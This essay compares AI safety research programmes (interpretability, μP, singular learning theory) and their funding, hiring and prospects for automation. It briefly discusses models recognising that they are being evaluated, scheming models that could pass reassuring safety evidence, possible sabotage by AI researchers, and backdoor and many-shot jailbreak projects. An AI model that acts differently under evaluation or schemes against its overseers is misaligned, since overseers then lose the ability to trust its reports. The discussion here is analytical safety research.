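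The strongest example of a leading developer using mechanistic interpretability is still Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested by using a single direction in its activations, one of the simplest tools in the field. The obvious alternative would be to write tests realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them, which gets harder as models improve.

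### μP in large training runs

Wide-network theory has produced one method that engineers have used at scale, μP. Its standard demonstration, a trial by Yang and colleagues on a version of GPT-3, is four years old, and *σTransfer* (2026), a paper on estimating how uncertain a model is, still cites it. Public evidence that the biggest developers use μP is indirect. The GPT-4 technical report lists the μP paper in its references but doesn't cite it in the text, and xAI's released code for Grok contains multipliers that look like μP's.

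Critics of the programme say that the engineers they have talked to do not find academic theories of training useful for language models. They count μP as a partial exception, though they think experiments alone could have found its rules. Simon and colleagues themselves write that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". The two sides agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether μP is the first of many such results or a lucky one.

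The most direct comparison with a simpler method went against μP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a formula for the best learning rate without using any theory of wide networks. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens each, trying a range of learning rates. For each size they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the rate and read off its lowest point. They then used a power law to estimate what longer runs would give. The result was a formula for the best rate in terms of model size N and amount of data D:

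best rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Tripling the model's size lowers the best rate by about 22 per cent, and increasing the tokens from 120 billion to 500 billion lowers it by about 39 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the rate from this formula and once with settings copied from a small model under μP's rules. At both sizes, the models trained with the formula's rate scored clearly better on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. The usual reason for preferring μP is that a single learning rate is thought to leave some parts of a large network undertrained. To test this, they searched for separate rates for four groups of parameters, but the best ones were close to the single best rate, and the loss barely improved.

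This is one study, and its version of μP combined rules from several papers for width, depth, training length and a form of regularization. An error in any of these rules could have made μP lose the comparison. But an engineer would have to get the same adjustments right in practice, and the fitted formula needed none of them.

A smaller study shows why a developer might accept the theory's prediction but not use it. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compared μP with an ordinary setup in models of about 10 to 500 million parameters, trained on records of user actions rather than text. The best learning rate transferred better under μP, varying by a factor of two across the four model sizes, compared with five in the ordinary setup. But the ordinary setup reached a lower loss at every size, so the team kept it and searched for a new learning rate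 at each size, which took a modest amount of extra work.

Tuning on small models does work at much larger sizes. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) used a two-step transfer method to choose the learning rate for a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. The full run trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the small runs used about 1 per cent as much compute. The loss did not jump suddenly during training, which shows that the rate was safe, but only full-size runs at other rates could show that it was the best. Successful transfer does not by itself confirm μP either, because the formula that beat μP was also extrapolated from small runs.

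Simon and colleagues credit theory with other practical results, including newer optimizers such as Muon, which some developers use in place of plain gradient descent. But they also list as an open problem why Muon and the older Adam outperform plain gradient descent on language models, so theory may have suggested Muon's design without yet explaining why it works.

### Singular learning theory

Resolution, whose founders include the heads of Timaeus, says that none of the existing non-profit groups working on alignment theory, Timaeus among them, has yet affected how deep learning works "at frontier scale". This is the clearest statement about adoption, and it comes from people with every reason to report a success. It doesn't rule out that a developer has tried one of SLT's methods internally. Because it also covers groups with quite different theories, it is as much evidence of the difficulty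 of getting any theory into a large training run as it is evidence about SLT.

SLT's record against simpler methods is mixed at best. The reward-model experiment gained about as much as a simpler method that needed no retraining, and in the bracket circuit ordinary curvature ranked the components in nearly the same order as the estimated λ. In the experiment that steered small networks between two bracket-checking rules, a researcher could instead use trial and error, adding each kind of string in turn, training a few networks and keeping whichever kind works. This takes little compute for tiny networks, so a formula that picks the right strings saves little. Each trial on a large model takes far more compute, so a formula that is roughly right and needs no retraining could be very useful. SLT therefore has its best chance of beating trial and error at the sizes where its own measurements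 are hardest to make.

μP also shows that a theory can reach engineers quickly when it concerns something they already adjust. Yang and Hu proved their main theorem in 2021, and the trial on the 6.7-billion-parameter model followed a year later. Developers already choose and weight their training data, so SLT's data methods would have a similar place to fit in. Measurements of λ alone would not, because no step in a developer's routine currently uses them.

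### Should early science have to beat simple methods?

Some defenders of interpretability think this comparison is unfair to a young science. They argue that if practical use were the standard, Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops, and relativity would have counted as a failure until the atomic bomb. They would rather ask whether researchers understand more than they used to, or have made predictions that could have turned out wrong. They point to evidence that networks store meaningful features in overlapping directions, and to rough accounts of the circuits that copy text and do arithmetic.

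Sceptics reply that much of this could have been guessed in advance. A language model plainly handles more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it must store them with some overlap. They also argue that the idea that each neuron represents one concept came from interpretability researchers, who only corrected their own mistake by giving it up.

The defenders' better evidence is a comparison with principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions in which activations vary most, without limiting how many are used at a time. People find SAE features easier to interpret than these directions, and at least one defender had expected the reverse for the most important features. The sceptics accept this but say that each SAE feature covers a tiny part of what a model does. A model run using only what the written descriptions of the features predict would perform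 about as badly as one that had received almost no training, whichever technique had supplied the features.

The defence is reasonable, but SLT researchers and wide-network theorists can use it just as well, so it gives funders no reason to prefer one programme to another. If funders do judge the programmes by predictions that could have failed, the strongest result is the equation Cohen and colleagues found for training at the edge of stability. The defence also assumes there is time to wait, as there was for crop breeders, who lost little by coming to Darwin's ideas decades late.

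### Decades without a theory

Sceptics of deep learning theory can point to a longer record. The field's roots go back to the mid-twentieth century, and its results have often failed to hold in practice. In 2016, for instance, researchers showed that standard networks can easily fit training examples with random labels. Nothing learned from random labels can generalize, so a theory that considers only what a network can fit cannot explain why the same network does well on real data.

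Simon and colleagues give several reasons why the next decade might be different. Deep learning has worked well in practice only recently, and some of what theorists now try to explain, such as the growing similarity between large models, appeared only in the last few years of scaling. Theorists can now test ideas quickly by experiment, where they once had only proofs. The field has also drawn physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

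How much these reasons are worth depends largely on when one starts counting. When nothing else is known about a problem that has resisted solution for T years, a crude rule puts the chance of a solution in the next t years at

t / (T + t)

The table applies the rule to a theory of deep learning, purely as an illustration.

| When the count starts | Years without a theory | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
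|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-twentieth century | 80 | 4% | 11% |
| Around 2012, when deep networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 18% | 42% |
| About five years ago, when scaling revealed much of what theorists now study | 5 | 38% | 67% |

The rule doesn't account for how many people are working on the problem or whether a solution exists, so these numbers are not reliable estimates. They show that someone who accepts the first argument of Simon and colleagues can be several times more optimistic than someone who counts from the first artificial neurons. Their last argument supports less optimism, because if a science normally takes several decades, counting from 2012 leaves many years to go.

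Simon and colleagues agree that building a theory up to language models will be hard and take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" of parts of the process, such as how to scale a hyperparameter, which can be useful even if nobody can explain the whole model. They also argue that finding the right basic objects lets people ask better practical questions, as the discovery of atoms did for the rest of science.

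Critics reply that so far the theory has mostly explained things experimenters had already found, and has mostly been useful for producing more theory. This is too harsh on μP and the edge-of-stability equation, but fair to the rest. Simon and colleagues also describe a psychology of networks, alongside their physics and biology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They place their own theory furthest from it. This is a further concern for safety funders, who worry most about a model's goals, because it implies that the theory can help them only through interpretability. To take invented numbers, if the theory had a 40 per cent chance of helping interpretability, and interpretability had an independent 40 per cent chance of helping with goals, the chance of both would be 16 per cent.

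### Dates and odds

Simon and colleagues list ten open questions that they expect a theory of training to solve "in the next decade", or by about 2036. Answers to several would directly help safety researchers. One is whether the features and circuits that interpretability researchers look for can be defined exactly. Another is whether training favours simple functions in some precise sense, which is close to what SLT researchers want to know about λ. A third is in what sense models trained differently end up with similar representations. A strong answer to that would help an auditor judge when findings about one model apply to another. Answers to other questions, such as how to remove the need for tuning, would mostly make training cheaper.

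Resolution has a much shorter timeline, and calls the difficulty of applying theory to the largest models within two to three years "immense". It hopes that a better partial understanding can improve the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, but doesn't claim that a theory of deep learning will be finished by then. It also wants to prove that, under some assumptions about learning, certain training methods become safe as the amount of training grows, and then to bring actual training as close to those methods as possible.

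A ten-year programme has time to define its terms and work up from simple networks, but a three-year one has to tie its work to something developers already do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team falls between the two, giving most weight to the next two to five years, and the ambitious camp sets no date. Experimenters can often report results within days, because their tests need only an existing model and a way to score it.

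None of these groups has attached a probability to its own success. Resolution comes closest, writing that all of its bets could fail and that it isn't confident that automating the research will work in time, but it gave no odds when it announced its $160 million. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and colleagues, gives reasons for optimism but no probability, although its title sounds certain.

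A funder could learn more by asking researchers in each programme for the probability of a specific event than by relying on the tractability ratings that O'Brien and colleagues collected. For SLT, the event might be a leading developer using susceptibilities to choose training data for a released model by the end of 2028. For wide-network theory, it might be μP or a successor beating a fitted formula in a run above 100 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers could forecast whether a tool that needs no labels will find a hidden aim that a linear probe and a text search both missed.

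## Who can do the work, and how much can AI do?

A programme's success depends on finding people to do the work. The four programmes recruit from overlapping groups, and AI systems now do part of the work in all of them.

### The training each programme asks for

SLT needs the widest range of skills. In April 2026, when it had about 20 staff, Timaeus (2026) advertised for an engineer and three research scientists, whom it divided into theorists, sampling specialists and experimentalists. A theorist should have a graduate degree, preferably a PhD, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Existing staff had backgrounds in fields such as algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and statistical physics. A sampling specialist should know the family of methods that includes SGLD well enough to improve them and run them on large models. Timaeus calls this work the "computational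 backbone" of everything it does, which fits the trouble Ji and colleagues had with SGLD on Pythia-1B. An experimentalist needs strong programming skills and should be able to scale an experiment from a toy model to one with over ten billion parameters. Timaeus did not require any applicant to have deep knowledge of SLT.

Simon and colleagues set a lower bar for starting in wide-network theory. They write that there is "no specific academic background required", and that the only definite prerequisites are undergraduate mathematics, familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn. They also advise newcomers to learn the tools of older fields, including statistical physics and random matrix theory (the study of large grids of random numbers), which are useful when theorists take infinite limits. And they warn against working alone, because reading online and talking to AI cannot replace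 a human mentor.

Interpretability requires less mathematics. Most of its methods, including the J-lens, need only calculus and linear algebra. Simon and colleagues describe the field as largely qualitative, relying more on human judgment of experiments than on compact laws. The scarce skill is therefore knowing whether an experiment shows what it appears to show. This skill also matters in experiments on training, and people can acquire it fairly quickly. The 28 researchers who competed with AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had each done technical safety work for at least a year, though the team notes that these researchers may not have been the strongest in the field.

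### Too few experienced researchers

Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. It says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams is one thing keeping funders from spending their money, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by hiring those researchers itself. It will hire at a range of levels but doesn't currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. Two years earlier, Timaeus was advertising for two research assistants on six-month contracts.

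Whether training beginners is worthwhile depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mentor loses 0.4 of a year's work in each of the first two years. The beginner produces 0.1 of an experienced researcher's output in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.7 in every later year. After two years, the net result is a loss of 0.4 of a year's work. After three it is a gain of 0.3, and after ten a gain of 5.2. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years should hire as Resolution does, but someone who expects it in ten would give up a lot of research by doing so.

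Resolution's founders acknowledge this drawback. They think that successful automation will make new ideas more valuable, and that healthy fields get many of their ideas from contact between generations. They are talking to organisations that focus on training people, and they would like the field to create posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that his group at Resolution, which studies the theory of minds, will recruit experienced researchers first and interns and junior staff later.

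### Does theory bring in new people?

Hiring a researcher takes her labour away from other safety programmes only if she would otherwise have worked for them. If a mathematician had a 10 per cent chance of joining an interpretability team, then when SLT hires her, interpretability loses, on average, a tenth of what she would have contributed there. Two programmes with equal budgets can therefore take very different amounts of work away from other safety research.

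Supporters of SLT think it attracts researchers from outside alignment. In its founding announcement, Timaeus described the theory as a natural bridge between alignment and established sciences, and planned a university course in Melbourne on mathematical methods in AI safety. It has since started a fellowship for tenured academics who want to contribute without leaving their posts. Resolution thinks it can attract leading theorists because alignment has no other large organisation focused on theory, and cites Murfet's move from pure mathematics as an example.

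One prominent case doesn't show how common this is, but the 2026 advertisement suggests that theory groups also compete for ordinary safety staff. Of the profiles it describes, only the theorist and perhaps the sampling specialist are likely to come from outside the field. Interpretability experience is an advantage for the experimentalist, and an interpretability team could equally well hire the engineer. Programmes that measure λ or susceptibilities in models with billions of parameters will need more experimentalists and engineers as they grow. A funder could estimate how much this hiring takes from other safety work by asking new recruits which other jobs they had considered.

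Wide-network theory probably takes even fewer people from safety work. Simon, Kunin and their 12 co-authors all list a university or research institute as an employer, and only Simon also lists a company. But for the same reason, a safety grant may pay for research that a university would have supported anyway.

### Why theorists hope to gain most from AI

Timaeus told applicants that its AI assistants already generate calculations, run experiments and write code, and that the main bottleneck is now "verification and supervision". It compared the work to supervising graduate students. If that is right, AI increases demand for experienced people, who are already scarce.

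Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 days to carry out and 5 days to check. If AI carried it out instantly, she could finish a project every 5 days instead of every 25, and faster AI could not shorten the checking. If a computer also did most of the checking and left her one day of it, she could finish a project every day, 25 times her original rate.

Resolution argues that theory can reduce the work of checking, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and even an informal near-proof is worth hundreds. Software such as Lean can check a fully formal proof line by line. A theory also makes predictions, so a claim that an AI system produces has to pass both a mathematical test and an experimental one. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 claims are true. An experiment that passes 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones lets through 45 true and 190 false, so 19 per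 cent of the claims that pass are true. A second test with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the share to 52 per cent.

In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, for example, an agent that tracked only accuracy would have recorded a success and missed what the second measurement of λ showed.

Theory is not the only programme whose results a computer can check, however.

| Programme | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
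|---|---|---|
| SLT | Formal proofs, and estimates of λ where the exact value is known | Whether the result applies to a large model trained by gradient descent |
| Wide-network theory | Predicted against measured loss or learning rate | Which simplifications keep what matters |
| Interpretability | Whether an intervention changes the output as predicted | Whether the explanation is right and complete |
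| Training experiments | Benchmark scores | Whether the benchmark resembles real use |

Chen and colleagues showed that agents searching for the highest benchmark score need little supervision during the search. Watanabe proved SLT's central theorem long ago, and most doubts about applying it to language models concern assumptions that only experiments can test. Resolution says that its proofs will be about toy versions of the problem, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

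Informal proofs can also contain errors that nobody can locate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Resolution's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated argument for a false answer. The honest debater suspected a flaw but couldn't find it, and neither could the person making the argument. Irving said there is still no good solution to this problem. A long near-proof written by an AI system could fail in the same way. A formal proof could not, provided someone had checked that the theorem means what people think it means.

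### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan in which each generation of AI researchers supplies the evidence that the next generation is safe. The objections come from people who don't want automation to fail, since the co-authors include Irving and Jacob Pfau, who also went on to help found Resolution. They assume that the AI researchers are not deliberately sabotaging the work and consider what could still go wrong.

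They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what a test on today's model implies about a more capable one and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

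Their example is ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of innocence start out even and each paper triples them. If the papers are independent, the odds reach about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would have produced the same reassuring results. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, even though a reviewer could find no mistake in any single paper.

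Bowkis and colleagues expect such problems to be worse when AI does the research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may make errors that no human would, so reviewers won't know to look for them. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and they produce more work than people can read carefully. In most sciences later results expose earlier mistakes, but here a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

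This supports part of Resolution's argument, since proving a stated theorem is a crisp task. But judging what a toy theorem implies about a deployed model is fuzzy. The two tests in the earlier example are also not independent if one AI system writes the proof and designs the experiment from the same mistaken assumption. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which should help with errors specific to one family.

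Bowkis and colleagues also describe one way to get reliable work on fuzzy tasks: train agents on tasks that people can check, then predict how the skill will carry over to the fuzzy ones. They list learning theory and interpretability as possible ways to make that prediction. People would then need some understanding from these fields before they could trust agents to produce the rest.

### Two rejected papers

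Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do research that has no automatic score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training set. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

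The agents did the engineering well, reviewing the literature, fixing faults on rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five. The other agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

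Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. Either way, a filter only removes bad claims, so it would not help an agent that had stopped proposing good ones. In the invented example, the second test helped because 50 of the 1,000 claims were true to begin with.

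Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to test stronger models.

Both questions were empirical, so the study doesn't directly test Resolution's claim about theory. An agent may learn more precisely what went wrong from a failed proof than from a reviewer's comment. But deciding what to prove takes the kind of judgement these agents lacked. Someone could test this by giving agents the question behind an unpublished SLT paper. Even within Resolution, Gillen says it isn't clear how much AI will speed up his team's theoretical work.

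### "AI will understand itself before we do"

Simon and colleagues give three reasons not to wait for AI to develop the theory, though waiting might be reasonable for funders if AI systems eventually become good theorists. First, theory is already useful, so work on it now should bring benefits soon. Second, they think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, and that breakthroughs will more probably come from human scientists working with it. Third, people concerned with safety will want some human oversight of AI unless they trust AI systems to police themselves completely, and a theory that people can understand would help with that oversight.

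The first reply is fairly weak for a safety funder, because the uses so far have mostly made training cheaper. The second is a forecast. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives it some support for mid-2026 models but is only weak evidence about later ones. The last reply is the strongest because it requires only that people be able to follow the theory, so it would hold even if AI became the better theorist. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow, and such a theory would be little help with oversight, however accurate it was. People would still need years of mathematical training to read and test an AI system's theory, and many of those who could get it in time are the early-career researchers whom Resolution does not plan to hire.

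## Why funders and researchers allocate differently

Resolution can plan to hire only researchers who need little mentoring because it has far more money than its SLT team had before. That team got its first public funding through Manifund, a website that gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they believe in. In 2023 Hoogland, Murfet and two colleagues posted a proposal there asking for six months' support to find out whether SLT could help explain how structure forms in networks during training. Hoogland (2026) lists eight gifts to the project, from $45 to $100,000, totaling $144,650.

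### From $145,000 to $160 million

Timaeus launched that October with four people. It received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) the same autumn, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*. Early in 2025, Timaeus reported having eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors and donors | $144,650 |
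| Autumn 2023 | SFF | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund regrantors and donors | $80,680 of $670,000 requested |
| 2025 | Several funders | About $2.5 million for the year |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution as a whole | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |

Growth was not smooth. In its 2024 request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus proposed four projects that would apply λ to safety problems, and it raised 12 per cent of what it asked for. Hoogland's closing report, from August 2026, describes what became of each project. The group did not build the detector for hidden backdoors, though another researcher later built one with a closely related method. It never started the project on jailbreaks that use many examples in one prompt. It did not publish its work on tests that look at how a model reaches its answers, but some of the ideas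 went into the compression study by Urdshals and colleagues. The project on whether training favours simple but deceptive solutions led to *You Are What You Eat* and then to the patterning experiments.

Only one of the four projects in the grant proposal led to its intended outcome. But that project led to SLT's strongest safety result so far, and donors had supplied just an eighth of the budget.

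Funding jumped in 2026, when Coefficient Giving agreed to give Resolution, originally called Sequent, up to $160 million. Resolution's founders had set out to raise $100–150 million, and ten times as much if their early research went well. Coefficient Giving agreed to the grant six weeks after their first conversation. It consists of a $108 million base and up to $52 million more, depending on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, this is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. The announcement explains why Resolution wanted the money but not why Coefficient Giving provided it.

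### SLT's share, and what the others get

Resolution has not said how it will divide the money among its research areas. It may not have decided yet, since it says its final portfolio will depend on which research directors join. Its launch post lists five areas, including learning theory, and SLT is one of the three kinds of learning theory it names.

In a hypothetical equal split of the $108 million among the five areas over three years, learning theory would get $21.6 million. If SLT took between a third and all of that, it would get between $2.4 million and $7.2 million a year. The lower figure is about what Timaeus already had in 2025. SLT's actual share could be larger, because four of the seven named founders come from Timaeus.

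Spending on interpretability is harder to trace. Much of the work discussed earlier came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which pay their own researchers. The sums made public are much smaller. For example, Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has personally regranted $5,400, $15,000 and $19,200 to research projects in the field.

Headcounts are a better guide. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of a survey of AI safety research, puts the area that includes SLT at 10 to 50 full-time staff. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates 30 to 60 for only one part of interpretability. Timaeus's 2025 budget was roughly $200,000 to $300,000 per person, depending on how many of its planned hires one counts. At that rate, the SLT area would cost $2 million to $15 million a year, and the "other" category $6 million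 to $18 million. These ranges overlap, so the evidence that SLT is much more neglected than interpretability comes mainly from the large company teams, whose costs are not public.

Universities, national science agencies and private foundations such as the Simons Foundation fund academic theory of deep learning. Much of that money pays for professors and students who also do other work, so any estimate of the total would depend heavily on what it included.

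Some safety money now goes to academic theory too. The Alignment Project, a grant programme set up by UK AISI, began in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Resolution's founders have since put it at £30 million. UK AISI chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications. They would receive an average of £450,000 each if all £27 million went to them.

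One of these projects shows why it is hard to add up spending by programme. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimizer designed so that its results follow a known probability distribution. Theorists could then calculate the distribution of outcomes instead of assuming, as SLT researchers do, that training resembles Bayesian learning. The project also addresses a danger that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues drew from the free-energy formula, that training could favour simple, misaligned solutions over more complex, aligned ones. The Stanford team hopes to steer training towards the aligned ones. A funder could reasonably count the project as support for wide-network theory, for SLT or for neither.

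### A worked allocation

Two invented programmes illustrate the reasons for disagreement. S is slow and ambitious, with a 5 per cent chance of ever succeeding, and would be worth 10 if it succeeded in time. M is quick and modest, with a 30 per cent chance of ever succeeding, and would be worth 1 if it succeeded in time. If they succeed, the median time to success is 8 years for S and 2 years for M.

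Suppose that half of the successes come within the median time m, half of the remainder within the next m years, and so on. The chance that a success comes before a deadline of D years is then

q = 1 − 2^(−D/m)

and a programme's value is p × q × W, as in the earlier formula.

| Deadline (years) | q for S | Value of S | q for M | Value of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
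| 10 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

M is better for deadlines shorter than about ten years, and S is better for longer ones. A funder who is unsure of the deadline can average the rows. If the deadline could only be 3 or 15 years, S would be better only if the funder thought 15 years was more than 55 per cent likely.

These are values for whole programmes. To decide where the next unit of money should go, the funder divides each value by the money that programme has already received, as in Cotton-Barratt's formula. If S has received 10 units and M has received 100, then at a three-year deadline S scores 0.0114 per unit and M scores 0.0019. The next unit is therefore about six times as valuable in S, even though the deadline is short and S will probably fail.

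By the same division, S keeps its lead at three years only while it has received less than 59 units to M's 100. One very large grant could eliminate that lead, so an argument from neglect that was right for Timaeus in 2023 needs rechecking after a grant like Resolution's. The formula also assumes that S can hire good people with the extra money, which is doubtful while experienced researchers are scarce.

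The next table uses the same three-year deadline and shows how much each term would have to change, with the others fixed, for S to equal M.

| Term | Starting value for S | Value at which S equals M |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 8.5% |
| Median time to success | 8 years | 4.2 years |
| Worth | 10 | 17 |
| Past spending (M = 100) | 100 | 59 |

None of these changes is large compared with the uncertainty about the real quantities, so two careful people could agree on nearly everything and still fund different programmes.

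### Deadlines and the worth of confidence

Resolution's founders expect superintelligence perhaps within a few years, yet they fund slow theoretical work. They must think S is faster, or worth more, than the example's starting values imply.

They hope that AI will speed up the research, but automation would speed up M as well. Halving both medians would have the same effect as doubling the deadline to six years, and M would still lead, by 0.26 to 0.20. The argument works only if AI speeds up theory more than other research, as Resolution claims.

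The founders also highly value a priori confidence, the grounds for trusting a system before anyone trains it, which they think the AI companies' mostly reactive methods are unlikely to give. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar case in *Import AI 461*. He thinks today's surprising failures are more or less acceptable because companies have learned to monitor and work on them. He expects that to stop being enough when AI systems build large parts of their successors, so he welcomes an organisation looking for stronger methods.

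On this view, the worth of S depends on how likely ordinary methods are to fail. Ryan Kidd, a Manifund regrantor who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, made the same point about "blue sky" research in general. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. He thought some of the research it supports had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical in the worst cases, for example if the first AI systems built to do alignment research don't work. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he added that it might also be critical if human-level AI takes longer to arrive than he expects.

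The worth of 10 in the example could come from such a calculation. If theory were worth 50 when ordinary methods fail and nothing otherwise, a funder who put the chance of failure at 20 per cent would value theory at 10. A funder who put it at 5 per cent would value theory at 2.5, and M would then beat S at every deadline.

Resolution also counts a negative result as useful, which raises p. If its researchers find only obstacles to alignment, they intend to say so loudly, which is partly why they chose to stay outside the AI companies. But to matter, the evidence would have to persuade developers or governments to slow down, and a proof about a simplified model of training might not.

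### How a funder judges mathematics

Most people who give money to SLT cannot check the mathematics. Kidd gave the 2023 project $20,000 after reading several posts and watching several talks, and he wrote that he still didn't entirely grasp the research direction. He backed it because Hoogland had impressed him as a MATS scholar and Murfet had impressed him with a presentation. He also thought the research area was promising and little explored, and that it gave physicists and mathematicians who cared about AI safety a way to use their skills. Hoogland had told him that one paper cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, so Kidd limited his risk by paying for half a paper and inviting others to pay for the rest.

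Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI, was more doubtful in his comment on the 2024 request. He praised the team for producing a lot of work quickly, but said he didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether it was tractable. He had seen other elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, turn out to explain little, so he wanted more evidence than usual. If SLT was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and move to something better.

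That prediction has held up fairly well. The 2023 proposal rested on the idea that sudden transitions dominate training. By 2024, Timaeus reported that larger models do not show the same sharp transitions as small ones, although it still found stages of development. Its later work relies much more on measuring how a network responds to changes in its data. The team changed direction, which supports backing capable people when the theory is hard to judge.

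A weakness of this practice, though, is that a later funder who sees several earlier ones on the list may be counting one judgement, formed in a small circle, several times. Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's shared office. Evan Hubinger, another 2023 donor, had been Hoogland's mentor. Manifund thinks that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF.

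Forecasts are firmer evidence for outsiders to check. The 2023 proposal predicted new techniques for alignment within two years. The patterning experiments came after about two and a half years and the first practical use after three, a modest delay. Early in 2025, Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for the most advanced models within 6 to 12 months. Judging by what Resolution's founders said about adoption in June 2026, it missed this target.

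Timaeus also said in its early-2025 update that advances in sampling had overcome the main obstacles to measuring λ in models with billions of parameters, and that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements. But consistent measurements can still be wrong, and the standard settings later failed when Ji and colleagues used them on Pythia-1B. Timaeus may have had better settings, but a funder in 2025 who couldn't evaluate the sampling could do little except trust the update.

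Manifund counts its 2023 grant as a success because Timaeus grew, merged into Resolution and received the $160 million. This shows that the early donors found a team that bigger funders later wanted to support, but not that the research has made AI safer. Manifund was also raising money for its next regranting round when it gave the example.

### Small donors and large ones

In 2023 Kidd thought that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and SFF were more reluctant to fund the project, or at least slower. Hoogland and Murfet needed money within a week to hire another research assistant. Richardson estimates in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the Manifund money sped the research up by months.

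A delay of a few months matters more when the deadline is closer. In the worked example, a three-month delay reduces the value of S by about 7 per cent if the deadline is three years away, but by less than 1 per cent if it is fifteen years away. People with short deadlines therefore have a reason to give quickly and with less checking, while those with long deadlines can wait for evidence.

Funders can also delay a grant by waiting for someone else to pay, hoping to save their own money. Manifund calls this "funder chicken." Kidd sometimes gives only part of what a project needs so that other donors can contribute, and he prefers projects that large funders are unlikely to support. Both habits make sense for one donor with a small budget, but if every donor followed them, a project that everyone liked could still run short. This may partly explain why Timaeus raised so little in 2024.

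Large funders can also change what researchers propose. Kidd noticed that the main AI safety funders had moved towards applied work and away from interpretability and the theory of agents. He worried that PIBBSS was becoming more mainstream in response, which he thought would be a mistake because the field needs a home for "weird ideas". He also admitted that he did not know how to evaluate speculative research and would rather defer to experts. A funder who wants unusual research therefore depends on a few specialists, who may favour their own kind of work.

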